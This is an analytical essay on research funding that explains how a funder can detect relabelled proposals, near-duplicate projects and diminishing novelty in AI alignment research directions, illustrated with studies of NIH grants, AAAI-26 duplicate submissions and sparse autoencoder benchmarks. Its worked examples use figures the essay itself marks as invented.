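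Here f is how often the topic occurs across all documents, and λ rises with how often a given document mentions it. A shared topic therefore contributes in proportion to 1/f. If both documents mention two topics equally often, one found in 1 of every 10,000 documents counts 100 times as much as one found in 1 of every 100. The newest terms in a program's vocabulary are rare, so an applicant who adopts a few of them can look much closer to the program. The proposal may also look further from the applicant's own past, because the new terms replace familiar ones. If NIH applicants did this, they moved less than the scores indicate, and a real change of direction costs even more than Myers estimated.

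For the scientists who did apply, Myers also measured how similar the request and their own proposal each were to their earlier papers. Each doubling of the request's similarity score was associated with roughly the same fixed increase in the proposal's score, so proposals did not depart from past work exactly as far as the requests did. A funder therefore can't use its call to work out how far applicants have moved from their past work, and has to compare their proposals with their papers.

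Even real moves into a direction may be temporary. Scientists who won the targeted grants in Myers's study published 16–24% more papers, but many returned to their main interests when the money ended, according to a summary of an early version of the paper by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

Funding programs also seem to change what researchers propose more than what they publish. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares health projects funded by the EU and NIH with the papers they produced. The programs clearly reshaped the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but so would sincere attempts to enter a new area that fell short. The study attributes the difference to structural constraints on how researchers produce health knowledge.

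Researchers who do move may also get worse results at first. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, compared millions of papers and patents with their authors' earlier work and found that new work tended to have less impact the further its authors had moved. A relabelled project continues work its authors already know, so it may well produce better-cited papers than a real entrant's first attempt. A funder that judged newcomers by early citations would then reward the relabellers. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought that the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough and that other explanations, such as the timing of rewards, were possible.

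### A test at application

To tell relabelled work from new research, a funder can compare the work's description with other records. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) does this for almost the reverse case, NIH awards that kept their funding while the wording of their summaries changed during 2025 reviews. The study treats a change in the summary alone as a change in description, but if other records have changed too, the research itself may have changed.

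A funder can apply the same reasoning to a proposal by comparing it with the applicant's earlier papers on four points:

- Vocabulary: what fraction of the proposal's technical terms are missing from the earlier papers?
- References: what fraction of the works it cites has the applicant never cited before? Anything too recent for the earlier papers to have cited should be left out.
- Methods and data: what fraction of the techniques, models and datasets are new to the applicant?
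- Question: would the result answer something that the earlier papers did not ask? Three reviewers vote on this after reading both questions in plain words, without the program's terms.

If only the vocabulary has moved, the funder should suspect relabelling.

AISI already collects most of what this test needs. In the expression of interest, applicants provide a problem statement of up to 500 words, a link to a career profile, and the five most relevant earlier outputs by them and any collaborators. Applicants will pick the work that sounds most like the program, which makes a change in vocabulary look smaller than it was. The latest ten papers on the applicant's profile would be a fairer comparison.

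Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks refining their proposals with a "research sponsor" assigned by AISI, so some of the wording in a full application may be the sponsor's. A funder should therefore score vocabulary on the first form, but may have to score references on the full application because the first form's 500 words leave little room for them.

Some difference in vocabulary is normal, because people write differently when asking for money. *Untangling the Web of E-Research* (2009) compared words in the titles of 341 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with those in published articles on research that relies on shared computing. "Collaborative" was the fourth most frequent term among the projects but fairly rare among the articles. "Grid", which refers to linking many computers together, was central to the articles but only moderately common among the projects.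 To allow for this, the funder can score proposals from people who have worked in the direction for years and compare newcomers' scores with theirs.

Two invented applicants to an interpretability program show how the test might work. Applicant A has published on compressing image classifiers by removing connections between their artificial neurons. A now proposes to "reveal safety-relevant circuits" by removing connections from the same classifiers, and will count the project a success if they stay accurate with fewer connections. Applicant B is a neuroscientist who has switched groups of brain cells on and off in mice to find which ones drive a decision. B proposes to do the same with features that a sparse autoencoder has found in a language model, and to check whether the model's output changes as researchers' interpretations of those features predict.

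| New to the applicant | Applicant A | Applicant B | Established researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | 21 of 30 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 25% |
| References | 6 of 40 (15%) | 27 of 45 (60%) | 20% |
| Methods and data | 1 of 8 (13%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 15% |
| Question, by reviewers' votes | 0 of 3 (0%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 33% |
| Vocabulary minus the average of the other three | 61 points | 6 points | 2 points |

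*All figures are invented.*

Vocabulary alone would not have separated the applicants, since both changed theirs, B more than A. Only B also changed its references, methods and question. The last row summarises this as one number that a funder can use to decide which proposals to read more closely.

A high number is a reason to ask the applicant a question, rather than to reject the proposal. The most useful question is probably what result would count as failure. If the applicant names only a loss of accuracy, the project is still about compression. If the applicant would also count it as a failure when the remaining connections didn't explain why the classifier makes a particular mistake, the project is asking a new question with old tools.

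The test will misclassify some individuals. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers are relabelling, and the test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 16 relabellers and eight real entrants, so a third of the flags are wrong. The correction for classifier errors in the previous section still recovers the true share from the total, since (24% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 20%. The test is therefore better for estimating how much of a direction's growth is relabelling than for judging one applicant.

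To estimate those error rates, a funder would have to wait for a sample of applicants to publish, then check what they had actually worked on. No funder appears to have done this for alignment research. Applicants may also learn to pass the test, since padding a reference list takes little effort and language models make it even easier to adopt a program's vocabulary. The methods and the question are harder to disguise, because reviewers can check them against the budget and the promised results.

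### Relabelling in other fields

Nanotechnology is a familiar example of relabelling, though much of the evidence is anecdotal. In *"NANO" A GIGANTIC LABEL* (2003), Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to the subject, complained that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and "using the name 'nano'" to dress it up. The Soft Machines blog post *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* considers what would happen if the funding dried up and the word "nano" doomed a grant application. The blogger's first reaction was that nothing would change, and that it was tempting to assume scientists would relabel their work again.

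*Selling science* (2015) used NSF's nanotechnology grants from 1976 to 2005 to test which projects attract the most resources. The results suggested that projects did best when they balanced resembling the rest of the field with standing out from it. Scientists therefore had a reason to make their work resemble the field, but we can't tell from the grants how many did so only by changing how they described it.

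Company taxes provide a much better measurement of relabelling. China gave large tax cuts to firms whose spending on research and development passed a threshold, so a firm just below it could gain a lot by moving other expenses into that category. Using tax records and a model of firms' choices, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research and development spending that firms reported.

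We can infer little about alignment from that percentage, because a company reclassifying its expenses faces different rewards and risks from a scientist writing a proposal. It is still evidence that relabelling can be common while most of the reported activity is real, so a funder that finds some relabelling shouldn't conclude that the whole surge is relabelled work.

### Safetywashing

A related problem in AI safety is "safetywashing", in which people present progress in making models more capable as progress in making them safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) used general tests of ability to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, then checked how closely results on standard safety tests tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, so a developer could make a model more capable in general and report its higher score on such a test as a safety result.

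The study covers models and tests from 2024. When a test's scores correlate closely with general capability, a funder can't use them to tell whether a safety project achieved anything beyond the general improvement in models. The test may still be relevant to safety, because a more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes.

This kind of project could pass much of the relabelling test. The applicant may have adopted new methods and read the safety literature but still be measuring general ability. Reviewers can catch this by asking how the applicant would show an improvement in safety between two equally capable models.

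### Newcomers and recast projects

Many of the people the test flags will have done what the funder asked. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the text of its $40 million call, encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics. It said that many researchers had switched into safety in the preceding years and done impactful work. It also warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to the risks that motivated the call. A newcomer who did this conscientiously would use many terms that were new to them.

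AISI also invited people who were only beginning to explore the subject. AISI's *Our priority research areas* organised its questions by discipline so that specialists could go straight to their own. AISI encouraged anyone who saw connections between their research and its two main challenges to submit a proposal. The challenges are to prevent AI systems from succeeding if they attempt dangerous actions, and to design systems that don't attempt them.

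Such invitations will attract recast projects, in which researchers bring their existing methods to a question that is new to them. These projects can be useful contributions, and sometimes they are what a funder wants. Someone who has spent ten years on the mathematics of auctions may see a flaw in a scheme for supervising AI systems that a newly trained alignment researcher would miss. In the test, a recast project has a new question but mostly familiar methods, so a funder should count it as entry into the direction even if it scores high on the last row of the table.

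Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of persuading people to move. The early version of the study that ACSH summarised was less encouraging, since it found more papers but no improvement in their quality.

A label can help create the field it names. Rip and Voß, in *Umbrella Terms*, compare nanotechnology, which became an established field under that name, with sustainability research, which did so only partly or not at all because several labels competed. Some scientists who adopt a label to get funding may end up working on the questions it stands for.

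A funder can sort its new applicants' projects into relabelled, recast and fully new, and publish the direction's share with and without the relabelled ones. It should repeat the comparison with the papers that result from the awards, and again a year or two after the funding ends, because by then some relabellers may have moved into the direction and some real entrants may have left.

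## Finding near-duplicate projects

After excluding relabelled work from a direction's count, a funder can check how many of the remaining projects repeat each other. A near-duplicate addresses the same question as another project running at the same time, with nearly the same method and material (usually the models and datasets studied). Near-duplicates are a more direct sign of oversubscription than a rising share, because a project that repeats another usually adds less than one on a fresh question. Even a neglected direction will have a few, since teams often don't know each other's plans.

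Some projects look like near-duplicates in a funder's records but aren't:

- Planned replication: a team deliberately repeats another team's work to check the result. Its proposal names the original and explains what a different result would mean.
- Independent discovery: two teams start from different questions or methods and reach the same finding. Their agreement is good evidence for the finding, and a funder could not have predicted it from their proposals.
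- Competing variants: several teams make different changes to one method and compare them on a shared benchmark, a standard test that gives each version a score.

A funder should leave planned replications and independent discoveries out of its count, and report competing variants separately.

### From summaries to confirmed pairs

The funder first computes an embedding of each project's summary, then the similarity of every pair. The usual measure for two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

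similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two proposals are proportional, and falls as they diverge. A computer can calculate it for hundreds of proposals almost instantly, so most of the work is deciding which similar pairs are near-duplicates. Even the most similar pair may be harmless. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) covers two rounds of proposals to use a research instrument, and the closest match between rounds was a proposal and its revised resubmission. A funder should remove resubmissions and continuations before comparing proposals.

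After scoring pairs of projects for similarity, a funder needs a cut-off for near-duplicates. It can set one by having people judge a sample of pairs at each level of similarity.

| Similarity | Pairs | Pairs judged | Near-duplicates among them | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 40 | 40 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 260 | 65 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 1,550 | 155 | 1 | 10 |
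| Below 0.85 | 43,000 | 150 | 0 | unknown |

*Invented figures.*

With a cut-off of 0.90, people would have to read 300 pairs to find about 38 near-duplicates. Lowering it to 0.85 would mean reading another 1,550 pairs to find about 10 more. The sample of 150 pairs in the last row contained no near-duplicates, but the rate there could still be up to 2%, or 860 pairs, so any figure a funder reports is a minimum.

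Two readers should then check the full proposals for every pair above the cut-off. A pair is a near-duplicate if the same result would answer both projects' questions, each team could follow the other's plan with minor changes, and the teams could swap models and data. If the teams share a question and material but have deliberately changed different parts of a method, the projects are competing variants.

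In *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026) describe a large real test of a similar procedure. They organised AAAI-26, an AI conference with 22,423 papers under review, and looked for authors who had submitted much the same paper twice. Staff at OpenReview, which runs the submission system, scored the similarity of titles and abstracts. For most venues, a language model then compared the full text of pairs that scored at least 0.9 and rated their overlap from 0 to 5. Three people read most of the pairs rated 5. The organisers rejected 141 papers, including exact copies that nobody needed to read in full.

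Exact copies were easy to find, but it was harder to spot papers that presented the same work in different words, or pairs that the organisers called "alternative universe" submissions. The papers in these pairs offered slightly different solutions to one problem, tested them on the same data and didn't mention each other.

The results show why people need to read the full text. Readers checked 73 top-rated pairs and confirmed 54, so about a quarter of these warnings were wrong. The model also missed some violations, including pairs it rated only 2. Abstract similarity had a correlation of just 0.49 with the model's ratings of the full papers, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically.

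Wagstaff and colleagues call their 0.9 cut-off arbitrary, although a later statistical analysis of pairs with a shared author put the boundary between ordinary and unusually similar pairs at 0.903. A funder can't simply adopt the same number, because OpenReview had rescaled each venue's scores to run from 0 to 1, so 0.9 meant something different for each venue. A funder comparing one year with another should use the unscaled similarity.

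### Counting projects instead of pairs

The number of near-duplicate pairs is misleading when a direction grows, because n projects form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Growing from 100 projects to 300 increases the number of pairs from 4,950 to 44,850. If one pair in a thousand matches by chance, the expected number of matches rises from about 5 to about 45, even if applicants choose topics exactly as before. The papers at AAAI-26 formed about 251 million pairs, so a chance rate of one in a million would have produced about 250 matches. Counting pairs also exaggerates the effect of a popular idea, since ten projects on the same idea form 45 pairs.

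The fraction of projects with at least one confirmed near-duplicate is better to report. It counts each project once, but it still rises with the number of projects. If each pair of projects matches independently with probability p, the expected fraction among n projects is 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1).

| Projects | Pairs | Expected matching pairs | Projects with at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 5 | 9% |
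| 300 | 44,850 | 45 | 26% |

*Assuming that one pair in a thousand matches by chance.*

To check whether size alone explains the share of near-duplicates, the funder needs a control topic with the same number of projects. The control should come from the same round, use the same application form and have no program of its own. If 26% of projects in the direction and 25% in the control have a near-duplicate, size is probably the explanation. If only 8% of projects in the control have one, applicants in the direction are bunching around the same questions.

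If no control topic is large enough, the funder can repeatedly draw 100 of the 300 projects at random, compute the fraction within each draw, and compare the average with the fraction for an earlier round of 100. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) solved the same problem for published papers by comparing 300 papers from each field and year with 3,000 from the preceding five years, so the pool stayed the same size while the literature grew.

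The uncorrected fraction is still worth reporting because, if it has risen from 9% to 26%, more of the direction's money now pays for repeated work, whatever the reason. The corrected fraction shows whether applicants have started choosing more similar projects. If they have, a funder might be able to change that by rewriting its call for proposals.

### Tests on grants

Most studies that match text across grants look for researchers paid twice for the same work, rather than separate teams with the same idea. Harold Garner, Lauren McIver and Michael Waitzkin published a well-known example in *Nature* in 2013. Virginia Tech's *Double-dipping scientists may have received millions in duplicate funding* (2013) reports that they compared 858,717 summaries of grants and contracts from four US government funders and a breast cancer charity. According to The Transmitter's *Money matters*, they then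 read the summaries of the 1,300 most similar pairs and judged that 167 pairs overlapped significantly. Those 167 pairs had received about $200 million, of which perhaps $69 million had paid for the same work twice.

The 167 pairs involve at most 0.04% of the grants. Garner thought the software had probably missed many other pairs, and that duplication could amount to 2.5% of research funding, or $5.1 billion since 1985. That estimate is more than 70 times the $69 million, and Garner based it on how often the software had missed plagiarism in papers. The team also couldn't confirm the pairs it found, because only the summaries were public. Scientists often ask different agencies to pay for different parts of one project, and those applications naturally share text.

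The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Has Controls to Mitigate the Risk* (2020) describes an audit of 116 NIH grants. The auditors, who could read the full files, used NIH's own text-matching tool to find similar grants, checked the applications, budgets and results, and found no duplicates. However, 71 of the grants belonged to three investigators, and only the other 45 were chosen at random. Finding no duplicates among 45 grants is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The audit also left out duplication between NIH and other agencies, which Garner's team had included.

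*PD³* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, used to check 442 proposals in 2025. With its help, experts found that 41 of them (9.3%) largely repeated earlier projects. This rate per project is closer to what a funder needs, but it doesn't show how often applicants in the same round proposed the same thing.

Bao and colleagues also tested how closely embeddings match expert judgment. Experts chose the five projects most relevant to each of 331 projects. When an embedding model chose five from a list of 30 candidates, 38% of its choices matched the experts', compared with 17% for random choice. The new software, in which several language models debate the candidates, reached 44%. Embeddings can help narrow the search, but they can't replace expert readers.

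For a funder worried about oversubscription, separate teams with the same idea matter more than one team applying twice. At AAAI-26, the language model gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 298 of 16,770 pairs of submissions with a shared author (1.8%), and to 41 of the 18,250 most similar pairs without one (0.2%). Separate teams may duplicate each other more often than the second figure suggests. The model was told to look for attempts to game the rules, and the top rating was for copied text, methods or results, so two teams that described the same idea in their own words would probably have scored lower.

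### Proposals written with language models

Language models could make proposals more alike by making their wording more similar or by leading applicants to the same ideas. Either would raise a funder's similarity scores, but only the second would produce more near-duplicate projects.

Papers have become more alike in recent years. Doron-Arad and Mossel searched more than 26,000 papers in eight fields for passages that closely resembled recent work by other authors. The average share of matching text in a paper stayed at about 0.4% from 2015 to 2020, then rose to 1.3% in 2025, when a quarter of papers had at least one matching passage. A language model compared the matched passages and found 139 pairs making essentially the same scientific claim in 2025, about five times the earlier yearly average.

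The rise seems to have begun in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so language models can't fully explain it. Two papers can share a claim or a paragraph of explanation and still address different questions, so the quarter of papers with a match weren't necessarily all near-duplicates.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on proposals in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They studied confidential proposals from two US universities and all public awards from NSF and NIH. They used word choice to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or edited, then measured how far the abstract was from work the same agency had funded the year before. Awards with relatively heavy use of language models ranked about 5 percentile points closer to the previous year's funded work than those with light use at NSF, and about 4 points closer at NIH.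 These estimates compare awards to the same researcher, so they don't simply reflect differences between people who use language models and people who don't.

Qian and colleagues tested whether only the wording had changed by having a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten versions were on average about as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the ideas in later proposals had also moved closer to earlier work. Language models may not have caused this change, since researchers may use them more for proposals that were already routine. The 5-point shift is also modest, and a proposal can be close to the average funded project without having a near-duplicate. At NIH, though, proposals that used language models heavily were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding, so ordinary peer review may not screen them out.

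Proposals that a language model generates on its own can closely match earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI systems, mostly proposals. The experts found that 24% either matched the method of one or two earlier papers step by step or took much of their method from two or three, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed this. Including cases where those authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. The documents didn't credit their sources, and the systems' own plagiarism checks had failed to catch the copying. The systems used models from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the percentages may be out of date.

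Such a system starts to repeat itself quickly, judging by figures in the same study. The system's original developers generated 4,000 ideas per topic and kept about 200 after using embeddings to remove repeats. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 and kept 138, so the extra 3,500 ideas added only about 60 new ones.

Suppose 30 applicants each ask a system like this for one idea, and it picks each idea at random from the same 200. There is about a 90% chance that at least two applicants get the same idea, and on average four of the 30 will share an idea with someone else without any copying. The overlap will be smaller if applicants give the system different instructions or develop the ideas themselves, and larger if the system picks some ideas more often than others.

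Comparison with a control topic from the same round helps here too, because its applicants also use language models. If near-duplicates rise equally in both topics, the program probably isn't the cause.

### The many designs of sparse autoencoder

It can be hard to decide whether similar projects are worth funding, as with sparse autoencoders. Researchers have published many designs for these models, which rebuild a network's activations from a few features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies that developed or used sparse autoencoders.

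| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| Early designs | Penalise the total strength of the active features, which keeps few active but also makes their values too small |
| Gated | Decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is |
| JumpReLU | Learns the strength at which each feature counts as active |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input |
| BatchTopK | Fixes the total for a batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next |
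| AdaptiveK | Sets the number from a learned estimate of the input's complexity |
| Matryoshka | Trains small sets of features, nested inside larger ones, to rebuild the input on their own |

Summaries of these projects would probably have very similar embeddings. Someone reading the projects in full would see that the designs from Gated to AdaptiveK are competing variants, because they all change how the autoencoder chooses its active features.

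Matryoshka sparse autoencoders address a different problem, called absorption. As an ordinary sparse autoencoder gets larger, specific features can take over some of the inputs that a general feature used to respond to. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for female words that stopped responding to the name "Lily" once a larger autoencoder had a separate feature for that name. The nested sets of features discourage absorption because the smaller sets have to work without the more specific features.

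Some differences between designs mattered, but no design was best on every measure. BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than TopK. Its results against JumpReLU were mixed when researchers put the rebuilt activations back into a language model and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka greatly reduced absorption and did better on tests of finding and erasing concepts, but rebuilt activations slightly less accurately.

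A single setting can matter as much as the choice of design. In one experiment on artificial data described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of the true features when it kept 20 active and 23.4% when it kept 50. The designs also share weaknesses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features respond to new texts that closely resemble the ones known to activate them. In all seven types of autoencoder tested, features responded less reliably on average as the autoencoders grew larger.

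Competition between variants is only useful if the benchmark can identify the better ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine other scores, a different version did best from each starting point.

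Two of the tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, did especially badly. Both delete features and measure the effect on simple classifiers that detect concepts. Scores on targeted probe perturbation could get worse as training went on. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect autoencoder for artificial data with known features scored lower than 11 of the 35 that Chanin had trained. Matryoshka's gains on concept-erasure tasks like these therefore deserve less weight. The audit did not examine its lower absorption, which is a separate result.

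The most reliable test in the audit checks whether a few features are enough to recognise concepts from 113 datasets. It could distinguish Matryoshka from BatchTopK but was poor at distinguishing small variations on one design. If another variant's improvement would be too small for the benchmark to detect, nobody will know whether to adopt it, so it adds little even if the idea is new. The money might then be better spent on a better benchmark.

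A funder can check for this problem before a full audit by asking a team to score the same autoencoder several times. When Chanin did this at one setting of targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and two scores had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. For the most reliable test, the average was 0.800 and the required difference was 0.008. Chanin's audit appeared in 2026, after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but a funder could have asked for repeated scores as soon as SAEBench came out in 2025.

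## Measuring whether each new paper adds less

Once a program's papers start to appear, a funder can check whether each one adds less than earlier papers did. The usual measure is novelty, or how far a paper departs from earlier published work. Average novelty tends to fall as any topic grows, even a healthy one, so a funder has to separate that effect from crowding.

### Four measures of novelty

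A funder that already has embeddings can measure the distance from a paper to the earlier papers most like it:

novelty = 1 − average cosine similarity to the k nearest earlier papers

A k of five or ten gives steadier scores than a k of one, because a single odd match matters less. An exercise in the textbook chapter *Detecting Emerging Topics* instead uses the distance to the average of all earlier papers. This is quicker to compute but can rank a copy as more novel than a new combination of ideas. Suppose a direction contains two equally large groups of papers whose embeddings are at right angles. A paper that combines the two groups' approaches for the first time could lie at the average and score 0, while a copy of a paper from either group would score 0.29. The distance to the nearest earlier paper would be 0.29 for the combination and 0 for the copy.

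Another approach is to list each paper's technical terms and count the ones that no earlier paper used. Counting new pairs of terms also gives credit to papers that combine familiar ideas. A paper with six terms has 15 pairs, any of which could be new even if all six terms are old. Authors can easily inflate the count by coining terms, so a funder might wait a year or two and count only the terms that other groups have adopted.

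Unusual combinations of references are a third sign of novelty. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, researchers compare how often the pair occurs across the literature with how often it would occur if they shuffled the citations at random:

z = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

A strongly negative z means that authors rarely cite the two journals together. Wu and colleagues cite research by Uzzi and others, who found that papers received unusually many citations when they built on tradition while bridging distinct research areas. Much alignment research appears as preprints, conference papers and forum posts, so a funder would do better to sort the cited works by topic than by journal.

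The disruption index uses later citations to estimate whether a paper has replaced the work it built on:

D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The disruption index is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. It runs from −1 to 1, and researchers often count citations over five years. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 from only three later papers, two in F and one in B. If another 27 papers cited one of its references but not the paper itself, its score would drop to 1/30, or 0.03. During a surge, many papers cite the same few founding works, so R grows and pushes scores towards zero, whatever the new papers contain. The five-year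 wait also makes the index too slow to give an early warning.

These measures can move in opposite directions. STITCHES's *Surgery research is becoming less disruptive* (2026) analyzes 2.4 million surgery papers from 1970 to 2020. Papers came to combine ideas more creatively, but they also became less disruptive: the average score was 0.0049 for papers from the 1970s and slightly negative, at −0.0017, for those from the 2010s. A funder should therefore choose its measure before seeing the results.

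### Why novelty falls in a healthy direction

Early papers introduce the obvious new terms, which leaves fewer for later papers to add. Suppose a direction has 300 concepts, and each paper deals with three of them at random. The first 100 papers introduce about 190 concepts, the next 100 add about 70, and the third 100 add about 25. The third batch adds 87% fewer new concepts than the first but is just as varied, since each batch on its own covers about 190 concepts.

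Later papers may also be more useful than earlier ones. The first paper on a concept often does little more than propose it, and it can take several more to find out whether the proposal was right.

Distances shrink for a similar reason. If papers lie at random on a flat map, quadrupling the number of earlier papers halves the typical distance from a new paper to its nearest neighbour. Embeddings have many more dimensions, which weakens the effect. In ten dimensions, the same growth shortens the distance by about 13%. A funder can remove the effect by comparing every paper with the same number of earlier ones, as Doron-Arad and Mossel did when they looked for matching passages.

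### Counting concepts in samples of equal size

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counted distinct concepts in equal amounts of literature from each period. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the titles of research articles, leaving out comments, replies and corrections.
2. Split each title into phrases at punctuation marks and at general words such as "study" or "method". If a phrase has more than three words, keep the last three.
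3. Put the articles from each period in random order and take enough of them to supply 10,000 phrases, which is roughly 3,000 articles.
4. Count the distinct phrases.

Milojević applied this method to about 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. The number of articles published each year grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold over the periods studied, while the number of distinct concepts per sample grew only a few-fold. During the Second World War, output in physics fell to a fifth of its previous level, but the number of concepts per sample did not fall. In the 1970s, that number grew at its fastest while output stayed flat.

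The counts were precise, varying by only 0.5% to 1.5% between samples from the same recent year. They were also sensitive enough to expose a database error. A spike in astronomy for 1963 came from 46 medical articles misfiled under an astronomy journal.

Alignment directions have far fewer papers than physics. The roughly 417 interpretability papers that Silva counted for 2025 would yield about 1,250 title phrases, barely above the minimum of about 1,000 that Milojević recommends. The 19 papers from 2020 would yield about 60. In a sample that small, nearly every phrase is distinct whether the topic is broad or narrow, so counting distinct phrases can fail to show that a topic has narrowed.

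A funder can get more phrases by using abstracts, which typically contain about 20 times as much text as titles. In astronomy, Milojević found similar trends with both. To check that the samples are large enough, the funder can repeat the count with half as many papers and see whether the trend still appears.

Whether growth appears to slow can depend on sample size. In *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent*, Wang and Wu (2024) counted concepts in the titles of language-processing papers and concluded that growth in breadth had slowed. In samples of 250 titles, the count rose by 7.2 concepts a year from 1980 to 2000 and by 3.1 a year from 2000 to 2020. But in samples of 125 titles, growth sped up from 1.2 concepts a year to 6.8 over the same periods. Many alignment directions would have samples closer to 125 titles.

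Team size can also affect the count. In physics and astronomy, Milojević found that papers by teams of ten covered about 85% as many concepts as the same amount of work by individuals and small teams. A funder that supports larger teams than before should compare papers by teams of similar size, or it may mistake this effect for crowding.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers in a direction publish 100 papers in the two years before a program and 300 in the two years after, and each paper deals with three concepts.

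| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 100 | 300 |
| Distinct concepts in all papers | 240 | 310 |
| Distinct concepts divided by papers | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Distinct concepts in a random 100 papers | 240 | 160 |
| Concepts that appear in only one paper | 200 | 150 |
| Concepts lost if one random paper had not appeared | 2.0 | 0.5 |

*Invented figures.*

A funder who reported only the third row would exaggerate the narrowing. That figure falls by 57%, partly because larger sets of papers always overlap more. In samples of equal size, the number of distinct concepts falls by a third. Growth alone can't explain that fall, so researchers are now choosing more similar topics. The direction as a whole still covers more concepts than before, 310 instead of 240.

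The last row is closest to what a funder wants to know. It equals the number of concepts that appear in only one paper, divided by the number of papers. After the program, the average paper is the only source of half a concept, down from two before. This figure also falls as a direction grows, even if researchers choose topics the same way. In the direction with 300 concepts, it would drop from 1.1 at 100 papers to 0.15 at 300. That drop is still a diminishing return, because fewer uncovered concepts remain for the next paper.

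The funder should conclude that the direction is still expanding, that its papers have become more alike, and that the next paper will probably introduce much less than a paper did before the program. This is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish that the direction is oversubscribed. Some of the repetition may be useful replication, and the best unfunded project elsewhere may introduce even less.

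The funder can check whether a control topic shows the same one-third fall, as it would if people had merely changed how they write titles. Comparing raw counts between directions won't show this. Milojević warns against comparing them between fields, because titles in different fields may differ in structure.

### Crowding in mature fields

The best evidence that crowding slows discovery comes from biomedicine. As noted earlier, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, by Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, found that clustering around popular drugs is efficient in young fields and wasteful in mature ones. The paper treated scientific knowledge as a network that scientists uncover through a sequence of experiments, and used published articles to infer how they choose the next one. Scientists mostly explored the parts of the network close to molecules that were already central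 and important. According to Wu and colleagues, simulations of thousands of alternative strategies found some that would have explored mature fields much more efficiently, but at greater risk to the scientists who used them.

This result depends on defining discovery as uncovering more of the network, which isn't the same as finding something useful. A funder that cares mainly about treatments might reasonably accept more clustering, because popular drugs are still more likely to work in new contexts. Most alignment directions are also only a few years old, so clustering may still be efficient in some of them.

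Researchers may have little reason to spread out on their own. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) found that rarer strategies in biomedical chemistry tended to produce more important findings, but the extra citations they brought didn't make up for the risk. Drug developers also often choose proteins that others have already tested, or proteins connected to those, according to *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023). They neglect less explored proteins even when evidence suggests that these play a part in disease and that a drug could act on them.

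Sometimes researchers cluster because they lack the tools to work elsewhere. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011) examines why research on human proteins stays with familiar families. A link to disease did not always attract researchers to a neglected protein, but they became much more willing to study one when tools for doing so were available. Falling novelty in a popular alignment direction may mean that neighbouring directions lack good software or data.

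### The dispute over the disruption index

Database errors can look like a fall in novelty. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science was becoming less disruptive, based on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) puts the reported fall in average disruption scores at around 90% between 1945 and 2010.

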